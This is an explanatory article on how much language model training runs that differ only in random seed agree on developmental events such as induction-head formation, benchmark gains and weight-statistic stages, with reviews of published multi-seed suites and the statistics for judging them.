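# Reproducibility of developmental events across random seeds in language model training

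## What can differ between two training runs of the same language model?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers start with a network of random numbers, then use an automatic procedure to adjust those numbers until the model predicts a very large amount of text well. The starting numbers and the order of the text are both set by chance, so two training runs with the same design and the same text produce different models.

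Two training runs of the same language model usually resemble each other closely, but not in every respect. Researchers now train the same model many times to find out which abilities and internal parts appear every time, which appear only sometimes, and how closely the timing agrees. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most studies of how a model computes something look at a single model, often at a single point in its training. They add that a researcher who compares several copies and reports only what the copies share has already decided that the differences are noise and need no explanation.

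### How training works

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Pythia, a family of openly published models from the research group EleutherAI, ranges from 14 million to 12 billion weights.

In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model receives a sequence of tokens and outputs, at every position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up which token really came next. Its measure of error, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

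loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(actual next token)

where N is the number of predictions. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. A model with random weights spreads its probability almost evenly, which with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens costs about 10.8 per prediction. For every weight, the program works out which way a small change would lower the loss, and it shifts all the weights a little in that direction. One such update is a step, and the text that goes into it is a batch.

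The Pythia models train for 143,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,049 tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). The training program saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at fixed steps, with eleven before step 1,000 and one every thousand steps from there on. By testing the checkpoints in order, a researcher can see roughly when an ability or an internal part of the model first appeared. A change that can be dated this way is called a developmental event, and the step at which it begins, by some stated criterion, is its onset.

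After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model by continuing to train it, usually for far fewer steps, on narrower material such as example conversations or a single task. Fine-tuning involves its own random choices, but they may matter less than those made in pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained small models on statements about distances and other relations among 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them to compute angles between lines that join cities. They fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models fourteen times each, changing only the order of the fine-tuning data. Results mostly varied much less between runs from the same pretrained model than between different pretrained models. Only the models of borderline quality varied considerably from run to run.

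### What a seed controls

A run is one complete training of a model from its starting weights. The recipe is everything about a run except its random choices: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the size, and the rule for updating weights with all its settings. A random-number generator makes the random choices, and its output depends entirely on its starting number, the random seed. Training again with the same recipe and a different seed gives a second run of the same model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives an example with a three-billion-weight model, in which each extra seed changed the starting weights and the data order but no other setting.

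A seed can determine four things. The first is the initialization, the random values the weights start with. These must be random because identical parts of a network would receive identical updates and stay identical. The second is the data order, the order in which the model receives text. The third is packing. Documents vary in length but training sequences do not, so software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into equal pieces. The program that trained the Pythia models shuffles the documents before packing them, so a new seed changes the cuts as well as the order. Two such runs train on the same documents but rarely on the same sequences, so van der Wal and colleagues use the term "batch composition" instead of "data order". The fourth, in recipes that use dropout, is which random portion of the network's internal values is switched off at each step.

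Changing the seed does not always change all of these sources of randomness. In the code for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling. All three seeds used the same order of training examples, so the reported spread does not include variation from data order. Readers comparing the spread in two papers need to check what the seed controlled in each.

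Researchers can also vary the sources of randomness one at a time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares groups of five models, each with 300 million weights. The standard deviation in final loss was 0.0082 when both the initialization and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs per group are too few to rank the two sources, but either one alone appears to produce most of the spread. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which kinds of text matter most at each stage of training and reports similar stages whichever source varied, with perhaps slightly more variation from data order.

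Two runs with the same seed can still differ because computers round, and processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. The effect on the finished model is usually small. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026), two runs with the same seed reached perplexities (the exponential of the loss) of 39.50 and 39.54, while the standard deviation between seeds was about 2.25. A published recipe also isn't enough to recreate a particular run unless it includes the data order. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained the smallest Pythia model on the same text in a different order and on different hardware, and warns that the result is not the original run.

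### Attention heads and the induction head

To compare two runs, it helps to follow one internal part through both. The best-studied candidate is the induction head.

Modern language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. At every token, a head spreads attention weights, which sum to one, over that token and the ones before it, then carries information from the positions with high weights to the current one. Training determines where each head attends. Some heads, called previous-token heads, end up attending almost entirely to the token immediately before the current one.

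An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. Take the sequence A B C A B, the example in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A good guess for the next token is C, because C followed B the last time. The usual mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token onto the one after it. The token C now carries a mark that B came before it.
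2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the second B. It attends to positions that carry the mark "preceded by B", which leads to C, and it raises the probability of C as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their ability to continue repeated sequences of random tokens, where no memorized phrase could help. The heads also affect predictions on ordinary prose. Once they have formed, a model reading the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* predicts the end of "Dursleys" far better, because the name has appeared before. It does worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley". In models with more than one layer, the heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. They never formed in one-layer models, because the mechanism needs two layers.

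### Six ways in which two runs can agree

Suppose a researcher finds an induction head in one run and wants to know whether another run has the same one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that parts of two models can be the same in function, timing, position, relation to other parts, or location among the weights. For repeated runs of one recipe, six questions cover most of what the experiments measure.

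**Whether the event happens.** Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models in which induction heads failed to form because each training sequence held 16 tokens or fewer. The heads also failed to form in artificial text where a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only one time in ten. These failures suggest a cause in the training recipe, whereas chance is a more likely cause when some runs of the same recipe form the heads and others don't. Near the limits of the conditions in which the heads form, a change of seed might well change the result, but Aoyama and colleagues trained only one model for each kind of artificial text, so they could not test this.

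The measured timing of an event depends on the criterion for its onset. Aoyama and colleagues give a model a random sequence twice and measure how much attention a head pays, at each token of the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. They plot this score over training, fit straight segments to the curve, and take the first bend as the onset. In each of six training recipes, the bend came at nearly the same step across three seeds. However, the model's accuracy at completing the pattern rises slightly later than the score. In the two-layer model studied in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the link between the previous-token heads and the induction heads strengthens from about step 2,000, while most of the change in the attention score comes after step 8,500. Two studies using different criteria could therefore date the same head thousands of steps apart.

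Two training runs can differ in the sequence of developmental stages they go through. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer model that learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, then formed previous-token heads, and finally induction heads. Wang and colleagues trained the model with four seeds and identified the previous-token stage by a fall in a measure of the model's complexity. Some runs showed no such fall, but every run ended up with at least one previous-token head.

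**Where in the network.** In the four runs of Wang and colleagues, the induction heads were all in the second layer, but in different slots: the seventh and eighth heads in one run, the first in another, the seventh in a third, and the second and fourth in the last. The slot is arbitrary because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training starts. The layer also varies between runs, and that difference could be meaningful. Trott found that the previous-token heads of the smallest Pythia model settled in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others, though they emerged at about the same time. Location can shift even within a run. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked three models with about a billion active weights and compared the set of induction heads soon after they formed with the set at the end of training. The models were still capable of induction,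 but only about a third of the heads that appeared in either set appeared in both.

Two runs can learn to continue a repeated pattern with different arrangements of attention heads. One model might mark each token with its predecessor, while another uses one head to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and a second head to attend to the token after it. Testing their behavior on repeated text would not tell them apart. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied such competing circuits in a simplified, attention-only transformer. The initialization determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp borders between the starting values that favored each one.

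Two runs can produce models that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A simple test is to give the model a repeated string of random tokens. A model that has memorized common phrases predicts ordinary text well but fails on this test, whereas a model with an induction head continues the string. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the starting weights altered accuracy on inputs unlike the training data about as much as changing the data order did, and neither affected accuracy on familiar inputs.

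Two runs that agree in one of these senses may differ in the others. Even deciding whether an induction head formed requires a threshold, because heads vary in strength. In all five initializations in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the model's eight second-layer heads ranged from weak to strong, and stronger heads did better when researchers tested each one with the other seven disabled.

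### Convergent and contingent outcomes

An outcome is convergent if nearly every run of a training recipe reaches it, and contingent if some runs reach it and others don't. Most outcomes fall somewhere between these extremes, so the share of runs that reach an outcome is more useful than a label. For events with an identifiable onset, it also helps to report how much the onset varies among the runs that reach them.

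The share depends heavily on how the researcher describes the outcome. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in initialization and data order, then fine-tuned each one and tested it on cases that mixed two groups of cities that the fine-tuning data had kept apart. These models look convergent in one row of the table below and contingent in the next, and the same is true of the four models of Wang and colleagues.

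| Outcome | Runs that reach it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining loss within a 5% band | 278 of 278 | Yang and Park |
| Accuracy on mixed city groups of 0.205 or more (above the level of chance) | 62 of 278 (22%) | Yang and Park |
| The same accuracy at 0.30 or more | 15 of 278 (5%) | Yang and Park |
| The same accuracy at 0.40 or more | 3 of 278 (1%) | Yang and Park |
| At least one induction head | 4 of 4 | Wang and colleagues |
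| Two induction heads | 2 of 4 | Wang and colleagues |

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation across seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues use as their definition of stability. Its precision is limited by the spacing between checkpoints. Pythia has a checkpoint at step 512 and the next at step 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 950 in two runs would both first appear at step 1,000, and the runs would seem to agree perfectly.

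## Which repeated training runs exist, and how much can they show?

Repeating a pretraining run costs as much as the first run, so most researchers use a few suites of repeated runs that others have published. Their choice of suite limits what they can find out, because a team training a suite on a fixed budget has to compromise on model size, the number of runs or the number of checkpoints.

### The available suites

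*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 copies of BERT-Base trained at Google. BERT is an older kind of language model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next word. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips. The team released intermediate checkpoints for only five of the runs, the earliest at step 20,000 of two million. The suite is therefore better for comparing finished models than for finding when events happen during training.

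Stanford CRFM (2021), Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, trained fewer runs but saved far more checkpoints from each. It trained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which predict the next word, five times each and saved 610 checkpoints per run. The files took up 22 terabytes, and the first public release included only some of them. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* now offers all ten models.

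Those runs were difficult to finish because numbers inside the attention heads grew until they overflowed the 16-bit number format. This happened at different points in different runs, and the problem was worse in larger models. Doing that calculation in a 32-bit format with some extra scaling fixed it. The team also published the logs of its failed runs, which is useful because a suite normally contains only the runs that finished. If a team replaces each crashed run with a new seed without reporting it, training will look more stable than it is.

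Of the suites with many complete runs per model size, PolyPythias covers the widest range of sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 runs across five of the original Pythia models, for a total of ten runs at each size from 14 million to 410 million weights. They went no larger because of the cost. Only the 160-million-weight model also has runs that separate the two main sources of randomness. The documentation page for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists three runs that differ from the original only in data order and three that differ only in starting weights.

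All ten PolyPythias runs at each size are supposed to use the standard version of the Pile, a large collection of English documents. However, at 14 and 31 million weights, the online list of models from van der Wal and colleagues includes an original model trained on text with duplicates removed. Comparing that model with the nine newer ones would change the data as well as the seed, so users should check which model they treat as the original run.

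The largest model trained ten times comes from Meta. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten seven-billion-parameter models with the Llama 2 architecture, using different starting weights but the same data order. Meta had not released these models when van der Wal and colleagues reviewed the existing suites in 2025.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small experiments can predict which training text will produce the best large model. It trained 1,050 models, using three seeds for each combination of 25 text mixtures and 14 model sizes. Only the largest size, one billion weights, has three complete runs per mixture. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned computation.

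For Parc, a newer suite, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six seeds each of a Pythia transformer and two non-transformer networks, Mamba and RWKV (*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*). For a given seed, all three networks receive the same text at the same steps, so researchers can compare architectures with the data order held constant.

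| Suite | Weights per model | Runs | Checkpoints per run | What differs between runs | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues | about 110M | 25 | 28 intermediate ones for 5 runs; final model only for the other 20 | Starting weights and data order | Yes |
| GPT-2 runs, Stanford CRFM | 124M, 355M | 5 per size | 610 | Random seed, with no further breakdown | Yes, at first only in part |
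| PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 per size | 154 | Starting weights and batch composition | Yes |
| PolyPythias with separate seeds, EleutherAI | 160M | 3 and 3 | 154 | Data order only in three runs, starting weights only in three | Yes |
| Llama-2-7B runs, Madaan and colleagues | 7B | 10 | 21 | Starting weights only | No |
| DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues | 14 sizes, 4M to 1B | 3 for each of 25 recipes per size, all complete only at 1B | over 30,000 in the whole suite | Starting weights and data order | Yes |
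| Parc, Michaelov and colleagues | 130M to 169M | 6 for each of 3 architectures | 73 | Random seed; the three architectures share a data order | Yes |

Each Parc run lasts 4,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step. That is about 2.1 billion tokens, less than 1% of a Pythia run. Given the timing that Olsson and colleagues observed, a run this short may end before induction heads form, although a smaller batch might make them form earlier.

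PolyPythias covers the whole of training, but its early checkpoints are widely spaced. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) published *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, an extra run of the 160-million-weight model with a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. Its loss stays within 0.056 of a released Pythia model's from step 2,000 onward, but at step 1,000 the two differ by 0.287. The loss falls quickly at that stage, so a small difference in timing could produce that gap. Because this is a single run, it can't show how much the timing varies between seeds.

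### Testing one model and testing a recipe

Sellam and colleagues distinguish a model artifact, meaning one particular set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. Testing one model on enough questions gives a very precise measure of its score, but it gives little evidence of how a second run of the same procedure would score, and adding more questions doesn't help.

Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, estimates the average score a recipe would get over all possible seeds and all possible questions of the same kind. A bootstrap measures the uncertainty of an estimate by redrawing from the available data many times. With 25 runs and a test of 1,000 questions, the procedure is as follows:

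1. Score every run on every question. This gives a grid with 25 rows and 1,000 columns, and the average of the whole grid is the estimate.
2. Draw 25 rows at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some runs then appear several times and others not at all. On average about nine of the 25 are missing.
3. Separately, draw 1,000 columns in the same way.
4. Average the scores in the new grid.
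5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions.

The spread of the redrawn averages approximates the error in the original estimate, and the middle 95% of them gives an approximate 95% interval. This interval is for the average over runs and doesn't predict the score of the next run. Adding runs and questions narrows the interval but leaves the spread between individual runs unchanged. A recipe that averages 70%, give or take half a point, could still produce models that score 66% or 74%.

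If there is only one run, step 2 draws the same row every time, and the interval reflects only the choice of questions. Three runs are not much better, because the software can form only ten different combinations from the same three scores, and the interval does not account for kinds of runs that have not yet appeared. The mathematical guarantee behind the method also assumes large numbers of both runs and questions.

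To compare two recipes, the software calculates the difference between them in each redraw. If the second recipe modifies the first, for example by training each of the 25 finished models further, each redraw uses the same runs for both, so the peculiarities of a run largely cancel out. If the two recipes have separate runs, the software draws them separately. The share of redraws in which the supposed improvement is negative serves as the p-value, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

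Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, using 25 models for each method and 60 occupations. The p-value for the difference between the methods was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Resampling only the runs treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, and would have suggested a clear difference that the full analysis does not support.

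The original BERT shows why it is hard to judge a training recipe from one model. On most of the language-understanding tasks Sellam and colleagues tried, its score falls within the range of the 25 new models. It beats all 25 on a test that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, but does worse than they do on a reading-comprehension test. Chance may explain part of these differences, but the new models also trained on a different copy of the data and for more steps. Since there is only one original BERT, nobody can tell how much its seed affected its scores.

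### How far scores move between seeds

Madaan and colleagues measured the effect of the seed on 13 common benchmarks. For each one they took the standard deviation of the ten models' scores at each checkpoint, then averaged it over the 21 checkpoints. Beside it they set the sampling interval of a single model, which reflects the limited number of questions:

half-width of the 95% interval = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

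where p is the model's score and N the number of questions. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, has 10,042 questions. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 points, and the interval was ±0.93. COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, has only 100 questions, and the figures were 2.15 and ±8.30.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that seed variation is generally well below the interval. This is true, but it compares one standard deviation with nearly two. Dividing the half-width by 1.96 gives the standard error, which is the fairer comparison:

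| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | 95% interval | Seed deviation ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | ±0.93 | 0.4 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | ±8.30 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | ±3.98 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 | ±0.83 | 1.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | ±1.07 | 1.6 |
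| MMLU (exam questions), choosing a letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | ±0.72 | 1.6 |
| MMLU, scoring the answer text | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.22 | ±0.79 | 0.5 |

By this measure, seed variation is larger than sampling error on five of the 14 tests (counting MMLU twice). The two MMLU rows use the same questions and the same ten models, so question format also affects the spread. In the letter format, the models score barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so differences between seeds probably have little to do with knowledge.

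When two models are evaluated on the same questions, much of the sampling error from the choice of questions cancels. Madaan and colleagues therefore consider the spread between seeds more useful than the sampling error for deciding between two training recipes. Their estimates of that spread may be slightly low for this purpose because all ten runs used the same data order.

A finer measure could in principle make up for a shortage of runs. Besides counting right answers, Madaan and colleagues recorded the probability that each model gave to the right answer, and compared the ratio of the average to the standard deviation for the two measures. On COPA the ratio was 39 for counting and 662 for probabilities. Much of the gain comes from how they define the ratio, because a model that guesses on a two-option test already gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and the average was only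 0.538. If only the part of the average above chance counts, the ratio rises from about 14 to 46 on COPA and falls from about 390 to 230 on HellaSwag.

Other studies seem to find more variation. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained eight runs of a 1.3-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens and reports that changing the seed can swing accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Substantial variation remained when the data order was fixed. If a swing is the gap between the best and worst of the eight runs, it is typically about 2.8 times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation would be 0.7 to 1.4 points, within the range Madaan and colleagues found. Allen-Zhu also reports that HellaSwag is relatively stable. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points for some recipes at one billion weights.

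Averaging over many benchmarks hides some of the variation between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three runs of a three-billion-parameter model had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On a single grammar test, the same runs' scores spanned 1.6 points, and an experimental change to the training recipe appeared to lower the grammar score under one seed and raise it under another.

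The spread can be much larger after fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-weight model from Alibaba to reason in Greek by training small add-on matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. Three runs that differed only in the seed, which set the add-on's starting values and the data order, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. The usual sampling interval was ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training noise as roughly twice as large. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points, about two and a half times the sampling standard deviation of about 1.7.

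Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, for which Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The lower end is still above the sampling error, but the calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Two runs scored near 76% and the third scored 69%, which looks more like an occasional failure. In the low run, 41% of responses lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so some of the drop may reflect formatting instead of reasoning. All three runs still reasoned almost always in Greek. The result applies to one fine-tuning recipe, and the repeated fine-tuning runs of Yang and Park mostly gave similar results.

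Kirouane and Petrocheilos also work out how many runs per recipe a fair comparison needs. For a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% level, when the standard deviation between seeds is σ:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

With σ = 4.4, detecting their largest apparent effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect about 40. They did not have the resources for either, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. With the Llama-2-7B figures, four runs of each recipe would be enough to detect a half-point difference on HellaSwag, but detecting a two-point difference on COPA would take 25.

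### What a few runs can rule out

Many questions about development have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a run forms induction heads. Suppose the event happens in all n runs of a suite. If a share q of all possible runs of that recipe lack the event, the chance that n independent runs all show it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

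If all three runs show the event, the upper bound on the share of runs that lack it is 63%. Even if 60% of a recipe's runs lacked the event, three runs would all show it about 6% of the time, so a unanimous result is compatible with most runs lacking it.

For several suite sizes, the table gives this bound, the chance of missing an outcome that occurs in one run in ten, and the precision of a measured standard deviation if scores follow a bell curve.

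| Runs | Upper bound on the share of runs that lack an event seen in all of them | Chance of missing an outcome that occurs in 10% of runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 25 | 11% | 7% | 0.8 to 1.4 |

Bounding the exception rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without an exception, and bounding it below 1% takes 299. No suite of models trained on ordinary text comes close to these numbers for a single recipe, though the 278 small models that Yang and Park trained on artificial data do.

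Results from different recipes can be combined to bound their average failure rate. Aoyama and colleagues trained three seeds of each of six recipes, and induction heads formed in all 18 runs. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on the average failure rate across the six recipes is 15%. For any one recipe it is still 63%, so the data can't rule out that one recipe often fails while the others never do.

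Exceptions are much more informative, because one run that lacks an event by a reliable criterion is enough to show that the event isn't universal. A few exceptions still leave it uncertain how common they are, though. Van der Wal and colleagues classed two of their ten 410-million-weight runs as outliers, which is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 56%. If the share is 20%, three runs would have about an even chance of including no outliers.

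These bounds cover only the randomness that the seed controlled. If all ten Llama-2-7B runs formed a particular internal component, the 26% bound would apply only to new starting weights with the same data order. A different data order might delay that component or prevent it from forming, and the ten runs cannot show this because they all used the same text in the same order.

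## Do runs reach the same stages at the same point in training?

Repeated runs of one recipe usually start to improve on the same tests, and form induction heads, at about the same step. The main exceptions are at 410 million weights, the largest PolyPythias size, where two of the ten runs went wrong and the other eight differ widely in timing on one measure. Elsewhere the runs do agree, but probably less closely than they appear to in the published figures, because checkpoints are sparse and all runs in a suite follow the same training schedule.

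### Benchmark accuracy

Van der Wal and colleagues scored the PolyPythias models on eight standard tests at about 25 points in training. Every model performed at chance on four of the tests, including a set of hard science questions, so those four can't be used to compare development. The other four cover easy science questions (ARC Easy and SciQ), physical common sense (PIQA) and guessing the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). For every seed, accuracy on these tests rises mostly after step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens.

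The runs share a late decline in accuracy as well as an early rise. At every size except 410 million weights, accuracy drops between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and the smallest models lose the most. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the drop to saturation, a known problem in which a small model's internal vectors have too few dimensions for the vocabulary it must predict.

From step 3,000 on, the team tested only every 10,000th step, so they could have missed differences of several thousand steps between runs. The plots show the median and the middle half of the ten runs, neither of which moves much if two runs fail. Two runs with the same accuracy can also get different questions right.

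A temporary drop in accuracy can also recur in every run. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a test built around a repeated name, on which accuracy falls below chance for part of training. The dip appeared in all nine variants of the 160-million-weight model tested: three with a new seed, three with only a new data order and three with only new starting weights. The lowest accuracy ranged from about 15% to 36%. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with a different name improved the score in all nine, which suggests that the repetition caused the same kind of error in every run.

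### What the internal vectors encode

A model can hold information internally before it uses that information to answer questions. Researchers look for such information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a token from the model's internal vector for it. Van der Wal and colleagues used seven tasks: parts of speech, grammatical relations, semantic tags, named entities, which expressions refer to the same thing, sentiment, and topic. Each probe takes a weighted average of the vectors from all layers, with the weights learned along with the classifier. Because a probe can learn to map even random vectors to the right labels, the training loss penalizes the probe's complexity.

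The probes' scores begin to improve around step 1,000 and climb quickly until about step 10,000. After that they stay roughly level on most tasks, except in the smaller models. The curves are similar across seeds and model sizes. The average correlation between the curves of different sizes is 0.99 for the probes' scores and 0.98 for a measure of how compactly the vectors encode the property. These correlations are weak evidence that the timing matches, because any two curves that start low, rise during roughly the same stretch and then flatten will correlate strongly, even if one rises a few thousand steps after the other.

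The team also measured how much the probes changed between consecutive checkpoints, as an angle between 0° and 90°. The angle peaks near step 2,000 and declines to about 20° by the end of training. It closely tracks the learning rate, which scales the size of every weight update. In the Pythia recipe, the learning rate climbs during a warm-up that ends around step 2,000, then declines gradually. Larger updates should change the probes more, so part of the agreement between runs on this measure comes from their shared learning rate schedule.

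### Training maps

Tests and probes only detect what a researcher thought to look for. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, proposed a method that needs only the weights. They call the result a training map, and van der Wal and colleagues applied it to PolyPythias. It works as follows:

1. At each checkpoint, compute 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as their average magnitude, their variance and the largest singular value of each weight matrix (the most that the matrix can stretch a vector). Put all the statistics on a common scale.
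2. Assume that at each checkpoint the run is in one of K hidden states. State k produces statistics that follow a bell curve in 14 dimensions, with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ. A table of probabilities P(next state | current state) governs the moves between states. This is a hidden Markov model.
3. Adjust the means, covariances and probabilities repeatedly until the observed sequences from all runs are as likely as possible.
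4. Label each checkpoint with its inferred state, and draw an arrow for every move that at least one run makes.

The map is a line if all runs pass through the same states in the same order, and it has forks if they take different routes.

Van der Wal and colleagues used five states for every model size, which was close to optimal by a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. The table gives the average step of each transition and its standard deviation across seeds. The 410-million-weight row leaves out the two failed runs.

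| Weights | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5k ± 0.7k | 38k ± 3.5k | 72k ± 2.2k | 108k ± 2.7k |
| 31M | 7k ± 0.7k | 42k ± 2.6k | 69k ± 2.1k | 104k ± 2.0k |
| 70M | 6k ± 0.6k | 28k ± 3.1k | 58k ± 3.3k | 94k ± 2.5k |
| 160M | 2k ± 0 | 18k ± 0.8k | 61k ± 1.5k | 100k ± 1.6k |
| 410M | 18k ± 22.6k | 35k ± 24.1k | 73k ± 20.9k | 114k ± 4.9k |

(The paper's prose puts the two middle transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which doesn't match its own figures.)

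In models with up to 160 million weights, the runs agree on when each transition happens to within a few thousand steps, which is 2 or 3% of the step count for the last transition. At 410 million weights, the spread in the timing of the first transition is larger than the average. Since a step number can't be negative, the values must be skewed. For example, seven runs near step 10,000 and one near step 74,000 would produce these figures. The eight runs still finished with similar accuracy, so large differences in when the weight statistics change don't necessarily affect the result.

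The method has to assign every checkpoint to a state, so it divides even a smooth drift into separate states, and a transition in the map is not necessarily a sudden event. The last three transitions are fairly evenly spaced, as they might well be if the weights were changing gradually under a slowly falling learning rate.

Hu and colleagues found that whether runs split onto different paths depends heavily on the network's design and training settings. They trained 40 runs of a one-layer transformer on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113). This task is known for grokking, in which a model memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Some runs reached that point thousands of passes through the data earlier than others, and the runs took several routes through training. Adding a normalization layer and shrinking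 the batch made training about 30 times faster and left a single route. Conversely, an image classifier whose 40 runs had all followed one path developed a fork when they removed its normalization layers and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Runs on the fast branch needed about 3,500 steps on average, and runs on the slow branch about 7,300. The task stayed the same in each experiment, so these changes account for the difference in sensitivity to the seed. It seems plausible that the wide spread in the 410-million-weight Pythia models has a similar cause, but this is unknown.

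### The two failed runs

To find outlier runs, van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracies of the ten runs at each size and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average on any of the four informative tests. The rule flagged only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, which are also the only two runs whose training loss spiked suddenly. The rule works for rare failures but not for common ones. If three of ten runs failed equally badly, each would lie only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the rule would flag none of them.

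The training maps of the two runs differ from the rest well before their scores do. Both runs entered state 2 early and never made the normal move to state 3. Instead, they jumped to state 4 as the largest singular values and the spread of the singular values rose sharply, then fell back to state 0. Around the time of these later moves, accuracy dropped steeply and the spread of the singular values collapsed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* used an unrelated method and found seed 3 abnormal, with qualitatively different kinds of text mattering most at each stage.

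Van der Wal and colleagues then tried to predict each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. At 410 million weights, the prediction explained 99% of the variance. That figure is somewhat suspect, because four free predictors fitted to ten runs would explain about 44% of the variance in pure noise. Most of the variance also comes from seed 4, which has a fitted score of −2.80, compared with −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. (The paper calls these numbers regression coefficients, but there is one per run and they add up to zero, as predicted scores would.) So the map mainly separates one collapsed run from the others. At the smaller sizes, where no run collapsed, the prediction explained between 3% and 75% of the variance, and van der Wal and colleagues don't regard those maps as predictive.

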